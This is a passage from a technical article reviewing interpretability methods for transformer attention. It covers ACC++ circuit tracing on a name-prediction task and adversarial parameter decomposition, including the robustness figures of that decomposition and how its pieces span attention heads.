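The resulting set is not guaranteed to be the smallest possible, because the method ranks the signals once and doesn't update the ranking as it removes them. (Franco and colleagues tried updating it and got worse circuits.) The removals are also calculated from the activations of a single run, so they leave out any response from other heads. In separate experiments, however, the researchers removed or strengthened selected signals in the running model, which substantially changed its performance on the task of naming who receives a gift. Doing the same with random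 signals had much weaker effects.

ACC++ finds smaller sets of signals than an earlier version of the method, which used a linear stand-in for attention, and the results for the circuits are similar. The paper says its signals use a single singular vector in the vast majority of cases, but the share ranges from 46% to 82% across eight combinations of model and task, so "usually" would be more accurate.

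### One head, two reasons

The same study shows why it is risky to rely on one prompt. Franco and colleagues built 3,000 prompts for the name task from 15 wordings and both orders of the two names, then traced a circuit for each prompt the model answered correctly. In GPT-2, the circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, the circuits depended mainly on the wording.

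Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 attends to the correct name whether it comes first or second, but apparently for different reasons. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", several earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and a matching signal at the final "to" leads the head to attend to it. In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the correct name is "Justin", which comes first, and the head responds to more general signals about repeated or parallel structure. The combined signals it receives in the two cases point in partly opposite directions.

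A replacement could attend to the right name every time while using a single rule for both orders. If this account of the original is right, removing the "second item" signal should weaken the original's attention to "Kelly" but not to "Justin". The replacement would respond the same way in both orders, and a researcher who tested only one order might miss the difference.

The descriptions of these signals are less certain than their effects. A language model wrote them from examples, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 and 31% in Gemma-2 2B had a description that fitted the strongest examples significantly better than random text. Each example is a pair of tokens that the signal connects directly, so inhibitory signals, which work by suppressing other tokens, are harder for ACC++ to describe than to find.

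### Splitting weights under attack

Adversarial parameter decomposition, the method of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, builds interventions into training. It expresses each weight matrix as a sum of pieces, plus a remainder that makes the sum exact. Each piece reads one direction of the input and writes along one direction of the output. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so their directions don't have to be perpendicular the way singular vectors are.

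A separate network predicts how important each piece is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. A piece with importance g can be multiplied by any number between g and 1, so a piece with importance 1 stays as it is, while a piece with importance 0 may be fully present, absent or anything in between. Training requires the model's predictions to stay close to the original model's whichever multipliers are chosen. There are too many combinations to try them all, so training uses some chosen at random and others that an optimiser picks to change the predictions as much as possible.

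This is much stricter than requiring the output to match with only the important pieces in place. Even if the original weights don't contain the positional bias from the start of this section, a decomposition could include a piece for it that adds 2 to the score of A, and another piece that subtracts 2. The two cancel, so the pieces still add up to the original weights. The decomposition could then mark the piece that adds 2 as important, and both its opposite and the real feature as unimportant. With only the important pieces, the head attends to A and B with weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the decomposition seems correct.

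The optimiser can defeat this by restoring the opposite piece while leaving the real feature out. The weights become 0.50 and 0.50, which raises the loss if the prediction depends on them. The decomposition avoids this increase only if it marks more pieces as important or no longer includes invented ones.

After the real prompt "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word. A search without adversarial choices found six pieces needed for this prediction, which on their own raised the probability to 0.895. But when the optimiser could choose how much of every other piece to include, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included adversarial choices kept 150 pieces, with which the probability stayed at 0.443 under attack. The six pieces were enough to produce "her", but left out most of what the model needs to keep other words from becoming more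 likely.

The constraint is far from fully met. Cross-entropy rises from 2.71 in the original model to 2.84 with random choices and 2.99 when the importance values themselves scale the pieces. The original had reached 2.99 after 9.4% of its training. The KL divergence from the original's predictions is 0.83 when the optimiser takes 20 steps to find a damaging choice, but 25.3 when it takes 160. The paper argues that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable, so it is hard to say how much of this is a failure. Still, these figures leave considerable room for the decomposed model to work differently from the original.

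### Attention pieces that span heads

The pieces can span several heads because the decomposition treats each layer's full query or key matrix, covering all its heads, as a whole. The second layer uses 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, which form at most 720 pairs. Most of these pieces have weight in every head. How strongly a pair interacts can depend on the distance between the two tokens, because the model rotates queries and keys according to their positions.

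One query piece and one key piece, both active on nearly every token, interact strongly at short distances. This interaction looks like the source of the layer's attention to recent tokens. To test this, the researchers removed query pieces one at a time. Removing the query piece in this pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them. Removing any other query piece made no visible difference to the average pattern. On individual prompts, deleting only the interaction between the two pieces from the scores had a similar effect to removing the query piece in the pair.

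The same query piece also interacts with a key piece for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, but at longer distances. This interaction directs attention to the last boundary in the text, over a range that differs between heads. Removing the query piece would therefore disturb two behaviours at once. They can be separated by removing a single interaction instead. If a replacement has one feature for each behaviour, each feature should be compared with the corresponding interaction rather than with the whole query piece.

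Averages can also hide pieces that matter only occasionally. For example, the query piece for forms of "to be" is strongly active in both "there is" and "she is", but it usually matters only in "there is", where a key piece it pairs with is also active. Intervening on it in "she is" would suggest that the heads don't use it. Test prompts for a replacement should therefore contain both pieces of a pair.

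*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compares the attention patterns by eye. For example, it shows the pattern that the boundary pair would produce on its own next to the original one. Its analysis of attention does not quantify how closely the decomposed model's patterns match the original model's, and all the reconstruction results described above concern predictions.

The pieces belong to the original heads, so the comparison would be easy and would not require matching heads. One could run the model with only the important pieces and measure the total variation distance between each head's attention pattern and its original pattern, then repeat the test with the choices that the optimiser finds most damaging. If the patterns changed a lot before the predictions did, matching outputs under attack would not be enough to determine where the heads attend.
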